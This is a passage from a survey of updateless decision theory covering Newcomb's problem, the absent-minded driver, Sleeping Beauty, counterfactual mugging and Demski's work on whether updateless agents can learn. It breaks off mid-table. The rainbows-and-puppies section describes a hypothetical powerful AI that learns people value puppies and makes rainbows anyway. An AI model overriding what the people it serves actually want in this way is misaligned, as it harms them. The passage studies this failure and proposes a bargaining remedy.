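Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, also thinks the answer depends on how the predictor works. With the usual sums of money, EDT recommends one box if the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time, and Neal argues that a real predictor could reach this accuracy by exploiting statistical patterns. Neal thinks taking both boxes is rational in that case, because the choice doesn't affect what is already in the opaque box. Nearly perfect prediction would require simulating the person's thoughts. Even CDT then recommends one box,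 because the person can't tell whether she is the simulation. Neal therefore keeps CDT but applies it to different facts, whereas FDT changes the kind of dependence that counts.

### A theorem about the best decision theory

Sjölander proves that, under two assumptions, a new decision theory called personal decision theory (PDT) has the highest expected utility. PDT is about as far from updateless as a theory can be.

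In Sjölander's model, a set of functions determines every variable from background factors, which he writes as ε. They include everything about a person that the model doesn't otherwise explain, and a particular agent just is a particular value of ε. CDT maximises the population average E(U(a)), while PDT maximises

E(U(a, ε) | ε)

which conditions on the individual agent and all her background factors. The measure of success is E(U(d)), the average utility if a policy-maker made everyone follow decision theory d. This resembles the engineer's point of view, which Schwarz sets apart from the question of what is rational once a decision has arrived.

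The first assumption is that agents have correct beliefs about whatever quantity their theory maximises. A PDT agent therefore knows exactly how each action would turn out for her. The second is that a person's decision theory affects her utility only through the action it makes her take. Sjölander proves three theorems:

1. Under the first assumption, all EDT agents take the same action, and so do all CDT agents.
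2. Under both, CDT does at least as well as any theory that gives everyone the same action, including EDT.
3. Under both, PDT does at least as well as every other theory.

Suppose that 70 per cent of people would get a utility of 1 from smoking and 0 from abstaining, while the reverse is true for everyone else. Under CDT everyone should smoke, which gives an average of 0.7, whereas under PDT each person should do what suits her, which gives an average of 1. More generally, the third theorem shows that if each agent knows her best action and takes it, no other theory can raise the average, provided that nothing responds to the theory itself.

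A predictor does respond to it, so Newcomb's problem breaks the second assumption and the optimality theorem no longer applies. PDT takes both boxes there, since ε already fixes what the predictor has done. Let x be the small sum, z the large one, and Δ the amount by which following CDT instead of EDT raises the chance that the predictor expects the agent to take both boxes. If the predictor is accurate enough for EDT to take one box, CDT and PDT do better than EDT only if

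Δ < x/z

With $1,000 and $1,000,000, the limit is one tenth of a percentage point. Sjölander also assumes that the predictor treats theories with the same verdict alike, so any theory that always takes one box matches EDT. The theorem therefore doesn't count against updateless theories, whose recommendations differ from those of updateful theories mainly when something responds to the agent's policy.

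### An agent that plans for the worst

The other recent result comes from an experiment in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026). Its learning agent keeps a set of models without assigning probabilities to all of them, scores each policy by its expected reward under the least favourable model, and follows the policy with the highest score. When an observation rules out some histories, the agent's update rule adds a term for what the policy was worth in them, so their value isn't lost.

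In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque one $10 or nothing. The agent picks a probability p of taking one box. A predictor with accuracy α reads that policy and predicts one box with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). Always taking one box is therefore worth 10α dollars, and always taking both is worth 10(1 − α) + 1. The two are equal at α = 0.55. The researchers varied α from 0.5 (pure guessing) to 1 and averaged the results over 1,000 episodes. The agent followed the best policy in each case, taking both boxes below 0.55 and one box above it.

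This confirms that the program works, but it is weak evidence for planning for the worst. The researchers gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn and its beliefs never changed during the test. They also built the link between policy and prediction into its model. Updateless EDT or FDT would choose the same policies given that model.

The worst-case rule made a difference in another test, where the more rewarding of two options sometimes carried a small chance of losing 1,000. When 99 per cent of worlds had this trap, the agent using the worst-case rule had a median shortfall of 9.6 from the best possible policy, compared with 609.6 for a Bayesian agent that put the chance of a trap at 1 per cent. When 1 per cent of worlds had the trap, the worst-case agent fell short by 39.6 and the Bayesian agent by 0.4.

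### What is left to choose

Someone who accepts a priori evaluation must still decide what the agent should treat as depending on its policy. Updateless CDT may be good enough if predictors will examine the agent only after its rule is in place and it will never meet a copy of itself. Experiments could then, in principle, supply the information the agent needs. If others may already have its source code, an updateless CDT agent will give in to retro blackmail. An updateless EDT agent won't, as long as it sees its policy as evidence of what the old code would do, but it may also respond to correlations like the one between the lesion and smoking. FDT is meant to handle both kinds of case, but using it requires specifying which facts depend on the agent's algorithm, and there is no general method for this.

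The designer also has to choose between average and worst-case outcomes. An agent that follows the worst-case rule pays Omega if its only model is the ordinary fair coin, but refuses if it guards against each side of the coin separately. Keeping the prior doesn't determine which uncertainties should have probabilities.

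## Can an agent that does update reach the same choices?

When Omega reports tails, an updateless agent pays for the sake of a heads world that its evidence has ruled out. An agent that updates can make the same choice if it thinks it might be a simulation that Omega is running, after the coin landed heads, to predict its choice. If the agent can't tell whether it is the simulation, it can condition on everything it has observed and still give heads some probability. Allowing for simulation changes the agent's *self-locating beliefs*, its beliefs about where, when or which copy it is within a world. Such beliefs cause problems whenever several people, or one person at several times, make the same choice.

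### Ten people and one coin

The earlier puzzle about a million people in separate rooms is a variant of one from a LessWrong user called Psy-Kosh, in which updating seems to go wrong without any predictors, copies or memory loss. Ten people all want to raise as much as possible for a charity. They agree on a plan and go to separate rooms, and someone tosses a fair coin. On heads, a random one of the ten becomes a "decider". On tails, a random nine do. Each person learns whether she is a decider, but not how many others there are. Every decider then says "yea" or "nay", and the charity receives:

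| | Heads (one decider) | Tails (nine deciders) |
|---|---|---|
| Every decider says yea | $100 | $1,000 |
| Every decider says nay | $700 | $700 |
| The deciders disagree | cannot happen | $0 |

By the prior, yea is worth 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $550 and nay is worth $700, so they plan to say nay. Then one of them, Ann, learns that she is a decider. This was nine times as likely if the coin landed tails, so she now gives tails a probability of 90 per cent. Yea now seems to be worth 0.1 × $100 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $910, and she wants to abandon the plan. Every other decider will want to do the same, and they could all have foreseen this.

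Ann is right about the coin. If she bet her own money at those odds every time she became a decider, she would break even. Her mistake shows up when the prior values are split according to whether she is a decider:

| | Ann is a decider | Ann is not a decider | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yea | $455 | $95 | $550 |
| Nay | $350 | $350 | $700 |

Updating removes the middle column and doubles the first, which gives $910 for yea against $700 for nay. That would be harmless if Ann's policy made no difference when she wasn't a decider. But she can count on $1,000 only if the other eight deciders also say yea, so she is assuming that they reason as she does. By the same assumption, the others also say yea when she isn't a decider, and then there is usually a lone decider, who raises $100 instead of $700. The $910 figure omits these cases.

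Ann can update and still reach the same choice if each decider counts only her share of the donation. On tails there are nine deciders, so yea is worth 0.9 × $1,000/9 + 0.1 × $100 = $110 to Ann, and nay is worth 0.9 × $700/9 + 0.1 × $700 = $140. These values are in the same ratio as the prior expected values, $550 and $700.

Ann could instead follow CDT and treat the others' answers as fixed. If she expects them to say nay, then nay is worth $700 and yea only $10, because on tails her yea would spoil the agreement. But if she expects them to say yea, then yea is worth $910 and nay $70. Updating and CDT together therefore allow her to follow either the better plan, nay, or the worse one, yea.

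A small change in the rules removes this second possibility. Suppose the organiser picks one decider at random and acts on her answer alone. Ann's answer is then certain to count if the coin landed heads, but has only a one in nine chance of counting if it landed tails. The chance that the coin landed tails and her answer counts is 0.9/9 = 0.1, the same as for heads. Heads and tails again have equal weight in her choice, so she says nay whatever she expects the others to say.

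### A driver who forgets

A single person can face a similar conflict. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a man in a bar planning his drive home. The first exit from the highway leads to a disastrous area, which is worth 0 to him. The second leads home, which is worth 4. If he takes neither, he spends the night in a motel, which is worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one, he can't remember whether he has already passed the other.

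He can't plan to take only the second exit. Always exiting is worth 0 and always continuing is worth 1, but he can do better by leaving it to chance. If he continues with probability p at each exit, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so the plan is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

Now he reaches an exit. He always comes to the first one and comes to the second two times in three, so he thinks he is at the first with probability 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5. Suppose he reconsiders what p should be from here on. The plan is worth 4p − 3p² if he is at the first exit and p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 3p if he is at the second, which averages

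(3/5)(4p − 3p²) + (2/5)(4 − 3p)

The best p is now 1/3, which is worth 9/5, while his original 2/3 is worth 8/5. He has learned nothing he didn't already expect when he was in the bar, and he wants the same things, but he seems to have a reason to change his plan.

The driver's 3/5 probability of being at the first exit assumes that he continues with probability 2/3, but he then changed that probability for both exits. If he continued only one time in three, he would be at the first exit with probability 3/4. Piccione and Rubinstein calculate that the only plan he would keep after this kind of review is to continue with probability 4/9. That plan has an expected value of only about 1.19 when judged from the bar.

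Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that there is no inconsistency. On their view, a driver at one exit decides only what to do there. He has to take his behaviour at the other exit as given, although he knows that the same reasoning applies at both. If he expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other exit, then:

- exiting now is worth (3/5) × 0 + (2/5) × 4 = 8/5
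- continuing now is worth (3/5) × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + (2/5) × 1 = 8/5

Exiting and continuing are equally good, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. If he expected to continue more than 2/3 of the time, exiting would look better, and if he expected to continue less often, continuing would, so only 2/3 is stable. *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997), by the same three authors, adds that in general a plan that is best at the start is also optimal at the moment of action.

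Piccione and Rubinstein had proved a version of this result in their own paper, but they didn't think it settled the matter. In a reply to their critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), they ask why a driver who changes his mind now shouldn't treat that as evidence about what he will do later in identical circumstances. An EDT agent would ask the same question. They also object to a proposal by Itzhak Gilboa, who splits the driver into two agents, each equally likely to drive first. If one agent always exits and the other always continues, their average payoff is 2, which the actual driver can't achieve with any plan.

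*The Absent-Minded Driver*, a LessWrong post by Dai with the same title as the reply by Aumann and his co-authors, lists further drawbacks of their test. A driver who can't randomise has no stable choice. If he expects to continue, he thinks he is equally likely to be at either exit, so exiting is worth 2 and continuing only 1. If he expects to exit, he must be at the first exit, where he does better to continue. The best plan is still to continue, for a payoff of 1. In other problems, several choices may pass the test though only one is the best plan.

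Dai's own solution is a world program that calls the agent's algorithm once at each exit the driver reaches, with a random number as input. The agent averages the payoff over all the random numbers and returns "exit" for a third of them. It never needs the probability that it is at the first exit. This makes the calculation simple, but a participant in the discussion found it unsatisfying that a driver's beliefs about his location play no part in his decision.

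### Counting the same choice once

Much of the argument about the driver depends on the answer to the *Sleeping Beauty* problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. On heads, they wake her on Monday only. On tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, after erasing her memory of Monday. When she wakes up, how probable should she think heads is? *Halfers* say one half, because she knew all along that she would wake up and has learned nothing about the coin. *Thirders* say one third, because over many repetitions only a third of her awakenings follow heads.

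Suppose that each time she wakes, someone offers her a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. At a price of x dollars, a policy of buying loses x on heads and gains 2(1 − x) on tails, because she buys two tickets. Its prior expected value is

0.5 × 2(1 − x) − 0.5x = 1 − 1.5x

so she should buy at any price below about 67 cents. After waking, the most she will pay depends on her beliefs and on whether she thinks of herself as making one purchase or both:

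| | Counts only this purchase | Treats both purchases as one choice |
|---|---|---|
| Thirder | 67¢ | 80¢ |
| Halfer | 50¢ | 67¢ |

The second awakening on tails has to be counted exactly once, either in the probabilities, as a thirder does, or in the consequences, as a halfer can. A thirder who also counts it in the consequences will pay 75 cents for a ticket and lose an average of 12.5 cents per experiment. A halfer who doesn't count it at all will accept a bet that Piccione and Rubinstein describe, which pays her $1.10 on heads and costs her $1 on tails. She accepts it at every awakening, so she pays twice on tails and loses an average of 45 cents per experiment.

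Schwarz's draft paper *The Absentminded Driver* (2008) uses the halfer's method to remove the driver's conflict. When p is 2/3, a trip ends at the first exit with probability 1/3, at home with probability 2/9 and at the motel with probability 4/9. A halfer on the road keeps those probabilities for whole trips and divides each one equally among the exits the trip reaches. The plan is then worth (2/9) × 4 + (4/9) × 1 = 4/3 to him, as it was in the bar. The two values also agree for every other p, provided he assumes he will use the same p at both exits.

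A thirder values the same plan at 8/5 on the road. In the bar he would have considered 4/3 fair compensation for giving up the trip, but once he reaches an exit, as he knew he would, he turns that offer down. This looks odd, but it need not lead him to a wrong choice at the exit, because he decides by comparing exiting with continuing. Schwarz also objects that a driver who finds both actions worth exactly 8/5 has no reason to choose the 2/3 mixture over anything else. This is a fair objection to the solution Aumann and his co-authors propose. They show that the driver has no reason to leave the best plan once he expects to follow it, but they don't explain how he would arrive at that plan on the road.

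### How far can beliefs stand in for a policy?

Piccione and Rubinstein's result covers agents whose choice matters elsewhere only through exact copies of themselves. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) ask whether thirding and CDT can also reach the best prior policy when other people merely resemble the agent or predict it imperfectly. They rank policies as updateless EDT does. They test whether a policy is *ratifiable*, meaning that an agent that expects to follow it sees no single action as better than following it.

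In their main example, the twins Dorothea and Theodora have robbed a bank, and each must cooperate with the other or defect. Theodora takes a drug that makes her forget, and faces the choice twice. Whatever Theodora does, Dorothea gains 2 by defecting, and she gains 3 if Theodora cooperates both times. Dorothea thinks that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate on each occasion with probability

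F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

Dorothea would get exactly this dependence if Theodora ran three simulations of her on each occasion, then copied the majority's choice with probability 5/6 and did the opposite otherwise. There would be six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so a thirder assigns probability 6/7 to being a simulation. If she is real, cooperating lowers her payoff by 2. If she is a simulation, cooperating might tip the majority and help the real Dorothea gain 3.

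Judged by the prior, Dorothea's best policy is to cooperate about 88 per cent of the time, which has an expected utility of about 2.19. This policy is ratifiable, but so are two others. One is always defecting, with an expected utility of about 2.08. The other is cooperating about 36 per cent of the time, which has an expected utility of about 1.68, the lowest of any policy. If she follows that policy, cooperating and defecting look equally good to her, so she has no reason to change it.

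This follows from their general theorem that a policy is ratifiable exactly when no small shift towards any action would raise its prior expected utility to first order. The best policy always meets this condition, but so does a policy that is only better than similar policies, such as everyone saying yea in Psy-Kosh's problem. A policy that is worse than all similar policies can meet it too.

A finite number of simulations can reproduce F only if F can be written as a polynomial with no negative coefficients, which excludes square roots, for example. If F is continuous, increasing numbers of simulations can approximate it, and the best policies of the approximate problems approach those of the real one. If F is also differentiable, Cooper and colleagues don't need explicit simulations. Their "generalised generalised thirding" raises an agent's credence in being some part of the world according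 to how often that part acts and how strongly it responds to small changes in the agent's policy.

An agent therefore has to know how everything else responds to its policy before it can form these beliefs, and an updateless agent could use the same knowledge to rank the policies directly. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge this, since their aim is to find beliefs that justify a good policy rather than a method for finding one.

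The method can fail when F jumps. Suppose a predictor pays $10 only to agents whose policy is to pick left exactly half the time, and the agent gets a further $1 if it actually picks left. The best policy is to toss a fair coin, which is worth $10.50. A CDT agent will be content with tossing only if left and right look equally good to it, so its chance of being part of the prediction would have to favour right by just enough to cancel the $1. But the agent's beliefs about where it is shouldn't depend on the size of the bonus, and beliefs that cancel a $1 bonus can't also cancel a $2 bonus unless the agent is certain that it isn't the real one. Cooper and colleagues prove the stronger result that a single problem can defeat every theory of self-locating belief that meets two modest conditions. The first is that the agent gives some credence to being any exact copy of itself that might exist,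 and thinks its own action makes the same action by that copy more likely. The second is that it gives no credence to being in a situation that has no chance of arising.

They also show that their results hold only if everyone randomises independently, and they point out that ordinary observations cause a difficulty. If twins who reason alike wear shoes of different colours, each can see which twin she is. To cooperate in this way, a twin in red shoes must still give some credence to being the one in blue, which makes it hard to maintain that she is updating on what she sees.

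### Could the agent be Omega's simulation?

In the counterfactual mugging, the agent and its simulation can have the same evidence, so Garrabrant's argument for paying when Omega uses a digit of pi also applies when Omega uses a coin. If Omega says "tails" to the real agent when the coin lands tails, and to one simulation when it lands heads, an agent that hears "tails" is equally likely to be either. For a CDT agent, paying is then worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, which equals its prior expected value, because a simulation that pays causes Omega to reward the real agent. The agent has updated, but only on *hearing* "tails", which happens whichever way the coin lands. The agent doesn't need to be sure that Omega uses simulations. If Omega simulates the agent on heads with probability r, and otherwise withholds the prize, the agent should pay whenever r × $10,000 is more than $100,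 that is, when r is above one per cent.

This argument requires the agent to care about someone else's money. The simulation will never spend the $10,000, and Omega may switch it off as soon as it answers. An agent that cares only about the copy making the decision gains nothing by paying if it is a simulation and loses $100 if it is real, so it refuses. One reply is that a rational agent would change itself in advance so that its copies cared about each other, but that helps only an agent that made the change in time.

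The argument also changes the story, because Nesov's Omega is perfectly honest and this one tells the simulation something false. An agent entitled to trust Omega completely can infer that it is not a simulation. And if Omega makes its prediction by studying the agent's code, there may be nobody who hears "tails" when the coin lands heads. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might identify with a prediction anyway, because anything that behaves exactly as the agent does may deserve to count as a copy of it. Schwarz's man facing blackmail, who was sure that he was real, would not accept this.

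A recent argument connects the simulated mugging to Psy-Kosh's problem. Suppose a thousand copies of the agent share one bank account. Omega tosses a coin and gives green marbles to 999 copies on tails and to one copy on heads. The copies with marbles decide whether the account will accept a deal that costs $100 on tails and pays $10,000 on heads. Under the prior, accepting has an expected value of $4,950. But a copy with a marble gives tails a probability of 99.9 per cent, so if it makes Ann's mistake, it values the deal at 0.999 × (−$100) + 0.001 × $10,000 = −$89.90.

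Accepting the deal corresponds to saying nay, since it gives up something if the coin landed on the likelier side to gain more if it landed on the other. As the number of copies grows, a marble makes heads less probable, and the original mugging is the limit where heads has probability zero. So anyone who thinks Ann should say nay has some reason to think the agent should pay Omega.

The limit does matter for an agent that updates, however. With a thousand copies, the agent can correct its calculation by counting only a 1/999 share of the loss on tails as its own, which makes the deal worth −$0.10 + $10 = $9.90. The same correction works for any finite number of copies. But once the probability of heads is exactly zero, paying isn't worthwhile however the loss is shared. An updateful agent can then justify paying only if it might be a simulation, or if something else keeps the probability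 of heads above zero.

### Leaving out the question of which copy one is

Stuart Armstrong's *anthropic decision theory* doesn't use probabilities of being one copy or another. An agent first works out which other decisions are linked to its own, then chooses as if it controlled all of them. It weights the possible worlds by their ordinary probabilities, such as one half for each side of a fair coin. This is updateless reasoning applied to copies. Ann says "nay" because she treats all the deciders' answers as a single choice and still gives each side of the coin a probability of one half.

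The agent still has to decide how to add up what its copies gain. Take a version of Sleeping Beauty in which tails produces two copies of her who wake up separately, each with the chance to buy a ticket that pays $1 on tails. If she cares about the copies' total winnings, buying at price x is worth

0.5 × 2(1 − x) − 0.5x

and she pays up to 67 cents, as a thirder would. If she cares about their average winnings, it is worth

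0.5(1 − x) − 0.5x

and she pays up to 50 cents, like a halfer counting one purchase. Both versions of her agree about the coin and about what each copy will do. They differ only in whether two people winning a dollar each is better than one person winning a dollar.

Psy-Kosh's problem depends on this too. If each decider received the stated sum for herself and cared about nobody else, the expected values before the toss would be $455 for yea and $350 for nay, as in the first column of Ann's table, so everyone should plan to say yea. Nay is better in the actual problem because all the deciders are raising the same donation.

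An agent can bet as if it held almost any beliefs, given enough freedom over whose gains count. For example, suppose a coin is tossed ten times and each tails makes another copy of the agent. If money counts for more after some sequences of tosses than after others, the agent can be made to bet as though it were updating in nearly any way, including ways that break Bayes' rule. So if Beauty values her ticket at 67 cents, she may be a halfer who counts both copies' winnings rather than a thirder.

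In the mugging, an agent that follows Armstrong's theory can be certain that it is real and still pay. It only needs to treat Omega's prediction as linked to its decision and count the $10,000 paid on heads as a gain.

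## Can an agent that never updates its prior learn?

As long as locality holds, an updateless agent can adapt its actions to the evidence as a Bayesian would, as it does with Dai's urn. But a world where the agent is rewarded for what it would do elsewhere keeps its full prior weight, however strong the evidence against it. An updateless agent may never recover from a bad prior, though an agent that updates often can. In a May 2026 revision of LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* entry, Demski wrote that UDT works well in clearly defined problems with high prior probability but in some senses does not learn.

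### The same coin every week

*A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* (Demski, 2024) begins with an endless counterfactual mugging. The coin lands tails and the agent pays $100. Omega then returns every week, forever, to ask for another $100 because of the same toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000 in every week for which it predicted the agent would pay on tails. Demski assumes that the agent can afford to pay, values money in proportion to its amount, and gives later weeks less weight so that the totals stay finite.

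Each payment is worth $4,950 under the prior, before that discount, so an updateless agent that pays once will keep paying forever. After 100 weeks it has paid $10,000 because of a coin toss it lost almost two years earlier. Demski expects that many people who would happily pay in the first week would feel foolish by the hundredth, and that more of them would feel that way if Omega used a binary digit of pi instead of a coin.

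Dai thought that UDT handled this case well. Another reader saw no real difference between the endless mugging and a single mugging in which Omega asks for a recurring payment. That seems right. The agent learns nothing relevant after the first week, so any reason to stop in week 100 is also a reason to refuse in week 1. Demski later conceded that the example appeals only to people who already share his intuition, and he put more weight on a second example.

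### Lizard World

People who apply UDT to the counterfactual mugging usually take the prior from the puzzle, where the coin is fair, so the heads and tails worlds each get probability one half. A real agent has no puzzle statement to supply its prior, which contains many worlds besides these two. It has also existed for some time and gathered evidence that it is now facing Omega. Under UDT, it should pay only if none of the other worlds gives it a stronger reason to refuse.

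Demski imagines a prior that gives a 50 per cent chance to Earth and a 50 per cent chance to Lizard World. The lizards value updateful behaviour for its own sake, and they give a large reward to any agent whose policy agrees with updateful decision theory, apart from its response to this very incentive. The agent finds itself on Earth, where Omega reports tails and asks for $100. If the lizards' reward is worth R dollars, the prior expected values are:

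- for paying, 0.25 × $10,000 − 0.25 × $100 = $2,475
- for refusing, 0.5 × R

The agent therefore refuses to pay Omega if R is more than $4,950. It knows that it is not in Lizard World and that the coin did not land heads, but neither fact changes the weights. The lizards' offer is also a counterfactual mugging, and refusing Omega to get their reward has the higher prior expected value. The behavior they reward is arbitrary, and could just as well be never eating soup on Earth.

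The example also works with a weight below 50 per cent. If Lizard World has weight p, the agent refuses Omega when p × R is more than (1 − p) × $4,950. With a weight of one in a million, a reward of about $4.95 billion is enough. An agent needs a broad prior to learn about many different worlds, and a broad prior such as the Solomonoff measure gives some weight to many strange ones.

One commenter objected that every world that rewards some behaviour may have an opposite world that punishes it, so the two could cancel out. Demski agreed that he had overstated the problem. He now claims only that such worlds will often influence the agent more than its knowledge of its own world does, unless someone designs a broad prior to avoid this. Cancelling helps only if it is nearly exact. If lizards who reward refusal have a weight of one in a million and lizards who punish it have nine tenths of that,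 the difference of one in ten million still outweighs Omega's offer once the reward reaches about $49.5 billion.

Another reader suggested that an agent with limited computing power should spend it on worlds that are more likely and easier to analyse. This might protect an actual machine, but only by stopping it from working out what UDT recommends.

Dai asked why this was a special problem for UDT. A Bayesian might start out fairly sure that a god who never otherwise intervenes will reward her after death for not eating apples, and she would then never eat an apple. Dai expected a reasonable prior to give such gods very little weight, and saw no reason it should not do the same for lizards.

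Demski answered that an updating agent has more ways to escape. It can lose confidence in a strange hypothesis that predicts the evidence badly. If its prior favours simple hypotheses, the strange ones should either make sensible predictions or start out unlikely. People can also correct its estimates of how good its options are. But evidence and feedback don't change the lizards' prior weight, and a preference for simplicity doesn't clearly exclude them.

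Dai's god is a hard case for Demski's answer, because a god who never intervenes predicts exactly the same evidence as no god, so conditioning can't remove that hypothesis either. Demski's answer does establish a difference of degree. A bad prior can leave either kind of agent stuck with strange hypotheses that fit the evidence, but it can also leave an updateless agent stuck with hypotheses that the evidence contradicts.

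Demski qualifies this by adding that a hypothesis about lizards who care about behaviour in many worlds is simpler, because it doesn't have to single out Earth. But if utility has an upper limit, less of the reward then depends on behaviour on Earth. The lizards could avoid this by rewarding only agents who behave correctly in every one of those worlds, so that the whole reward is at stake in each.

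### Two conditions for learning

Demski proposed two ways to define learning for an updateless agent. Let P₀ be the agent's original prior, and let Pₙ be what P₀ would become if the agent conditioned on the first n pieces of information it receives.

In *Eventual Learning*, the agent at time t follows UDT with the prior P_f(t), where f(t) grows without limit. If f(t) equals t, this is ordinary updating, so f must lag behind t for the agent to keep any of UDT's advantages. Suppose the agent receives one piece of information a week and f(t) is t/10, rounded down. If Omega tosses a coin in week 50, the agent judges its options by what it knew in week 5, so it pays. If Omega asks for payment on that same toss every week, the agent pays until week 500, when the toss enters its prior. By then it has made 450 payments, totaling $45,000, and it stops paying. If Omega instead tosses a new coin every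 week, the agent keeps paying, because the latest toss is always too recent to be in its prior.

*Learning-UDT* is a stricter condition. For every n, there must be a time after which all the agent's decisions have the highest expected utility under Pₙ. This includes P₀, so the agent's decisions must eventually be optimal under its original prior as well as under each updated prior. No agent can do this in the endless mugging on one coin, because paying every week is optimal under P₀, while refusing every week is optimal under any Pₙ that includes the toss.

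An agent can therefore follow Eventual Learning in any environment, while Learning-UDT holds only if the old and new priors come to recommend the same actions. To satisfy Learning-UDT, a designer would have to find a prior that gives little weight to lasting links between worlds. Demski left open whether such a prior could also be rich enough for the agent to learn that it is in a counterfactual mugging and should pay. He used Eventual Learning mainly to show how easily UDT can fail to learn, and did not insist on it as a standard of rationality.

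He also staged a debate with an imaginary Bayesian, who objects that UDT departs from what is best in the observed world only when it has a good reason, and that a learning rule requires the agent to eventually ignore that reason. If the agent updates late, it is dynamically inconsistent and would want to bind itself against the later update. If its prior leaves out lasting links between worlds, it is deluded, unless no such links exist.

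Demski concedes that nothing rules out endless muggings or lizards in reality, though he suspects that an agent with limited computing power can believe in only finitely many such links at a time. He mainly replies that a reason under the prior may not be a good reason. Whoever sets up a decision problem assumes that the prior describes it correctly, but a newly built agent with a broad prior has no guarantee that its prior is correct.

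The Bayesian answer is that an agent must trust its own prior, because it judges no other beliefs to be more accurate. Demski points out that this holds only for beliefs the agent can write down in full. A patient can expect her doctor's opinion to be more accurate than hers without knowing what it is, and an agent can expect the same of its own later beliefs. In principle, the agent could allow for this without updating by deciding in advance how to respond to every set of beliefs it might come to hold. But those beliefs may be too large for it to represent, and adopting them when they arrive may take much less computation than planning for them all.

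The debate ends with a thought experiment about AI. Suppose designers know exactly what people value and can build a working UDT agent, but still need to give it a prior. The Bayesian recommends using people's own prior, but nobody knows precisely what that is. Suppose there are two candidates, and an AI that weighted them equally would act disastrously by the standards of the correct one. If the AI could find out which was correct by studying people, its designers would want it to update on the answer. Demski thinks people are in the same position as this AI, because they too are still working out which prior they endorse.

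Soto was not convinced that this kind of update is safer than others. Another agent could punish someone for updating on which beliefs she endorses, just as Omega in effect punishes updating on a coin. Demski hoped for a compromise in which the agent accepts Omega's repeated offer only some of the time, gaining part of the benefit without sacrificing too much in any one world. Soto replied that an agent can divide a series of offers this way, but still has to accept or refuse each one.

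A reviewer of Demski's essay, which LessWrong lists as *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, held that no agent can be perfectly updateless and also learn. The reviewer compared this to the problem of irreversible mistakes, in which an agent has to rely on its prior to judge which untried actions might be fatal, and so never learns about some good opportunities. Like the commenter who would have an agent ignore observations but act on calculations, the reviewer would have it keep its prior about the physical world but learn about logic. The reviewer believes that a formal version of this view implies something like Eventual Learning, but has not yet proved it.

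### Puppies and rainbows

Slepnev did not see why the AI with two candidate priors would need to update, since an updateless AI seems to learn perfectly well. In his example, one envelope holds $100, another causes a loss of $10,000, and a long calculation reveals which is which. An updateless AI does the calculation and opens the right envelope if it has enough time, and otherwise opens neither.

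Demski replied with an example that he developed further in *Geometric UDT* (2025). Before switching on a very powerful AI, its designers have narrowed human values down to two equally likely possibilities. In rainbow-world people value only rainbows, and in puppy-world they value only puppies. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 in rainbow-world, while filling it with puppies is worth 90 in puppy-world because puppies are harder to make. Within three seconds of starting up, the AI will know which world it is in.

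Suppose each possible set of values concerns only the world in which people hold it. The AI then learns what people want and provides it, as in the envelope example. But suppose people who value rainbows also care, just as much, about how many rainbows there would have been in puppy-world, and people who value puppies care about puppies in rainbow-world. The four policies then have these prior expected values:

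| Policy | Each cares about its own world | Each cares about both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 0.5 × 90 = 45 | 0.5 × (90 + 90) = 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | 0.5 × (100 + 100) = 100 |
| Make whatever people there don't value | 0 | 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 100 = 95 |
| Make whatever people there value | 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 100 = 95 | 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 100 = 95 |

In the last column, always making rainbows is best. The AI finds out within seconds that people value puppies, and makes rainbows anyway.

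Diffractor discovered this effect and called such values *nosy neighbours*. Locality fails here because of what people care about, not because of a predictor. In this example, it fails only if people care almost as much about the other world as about their own. If they care c times as much, always making rainbows is worth 50 × (1 + c), which is more than 95 only if c is above 0.9. But if puppies were so hard to make that a universe full of them was worth only 30, any c above 0.3 would be enough.

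Demski points out that values can reach into a world that doesn't exist, because one world can contain facts about another. Someone in puppy-world might run a detailed simulation of rainbow-world, or a mathematical structure might match it closely. A person who cares what happens in an abstract mathematical system, even when nobody is running it on a computer, already has values of this kind. Beliefs can have the same effect, such as the belief that Omega creates or destroys puppies in puppy-world depending on what the AI would do in rainbow-world. Demski doesn't want to give nosy values a probability of zero, because human values may well be nosy. A commenter noted that people whose values aren't nosy would not mind if everyone around them were being tortured.

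### Letting the hypotheses bargain

Demski's remedy is to choose a policy as if the hypotheses were parties to a negotiation. He uses a rule from the mathematician John Nash, which picks the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what each would get without a deal. In Geometric UDT, the fallback without a deal is the policy π₀ that an updateful agent would follow. The agent chooses the policy π that maximises

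(E₁[U | π] − E₁[U | π₀]) × (E₂[U | π] − E₂[U | π₀]) × …

where Eᵢ[U | π] is the expected utility of policy π if hypothesis i is true.

In the example with nosy values, the fallback is to make whatever people value, which is worth 100 if rainbows are right and 90 if puppies are right. Always making rainbows would be worth 200 if rainbows are right and 0 if puppies are right, a gain of 100 in the first case and a loss of 90 in the second. No policy improves on the fallback in both cases, so the AI makes whatever people value.

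A deal becomes possible if rainbows are twice as easy to make in puppy-world, so that filling it with them would be worth 200 to people who value rainbows. If the AI can also divide a world between rainbows and puppies, the policy with the largest product of gains is to make only puppies in rainbow-world, and to give three quarters of puppy-world to rainbows and the rest to puppies.

| Policy | Value if rainbows are right | Value if puppies are right | Prior expected value | Product of gains |
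|---|---|---|---|---|
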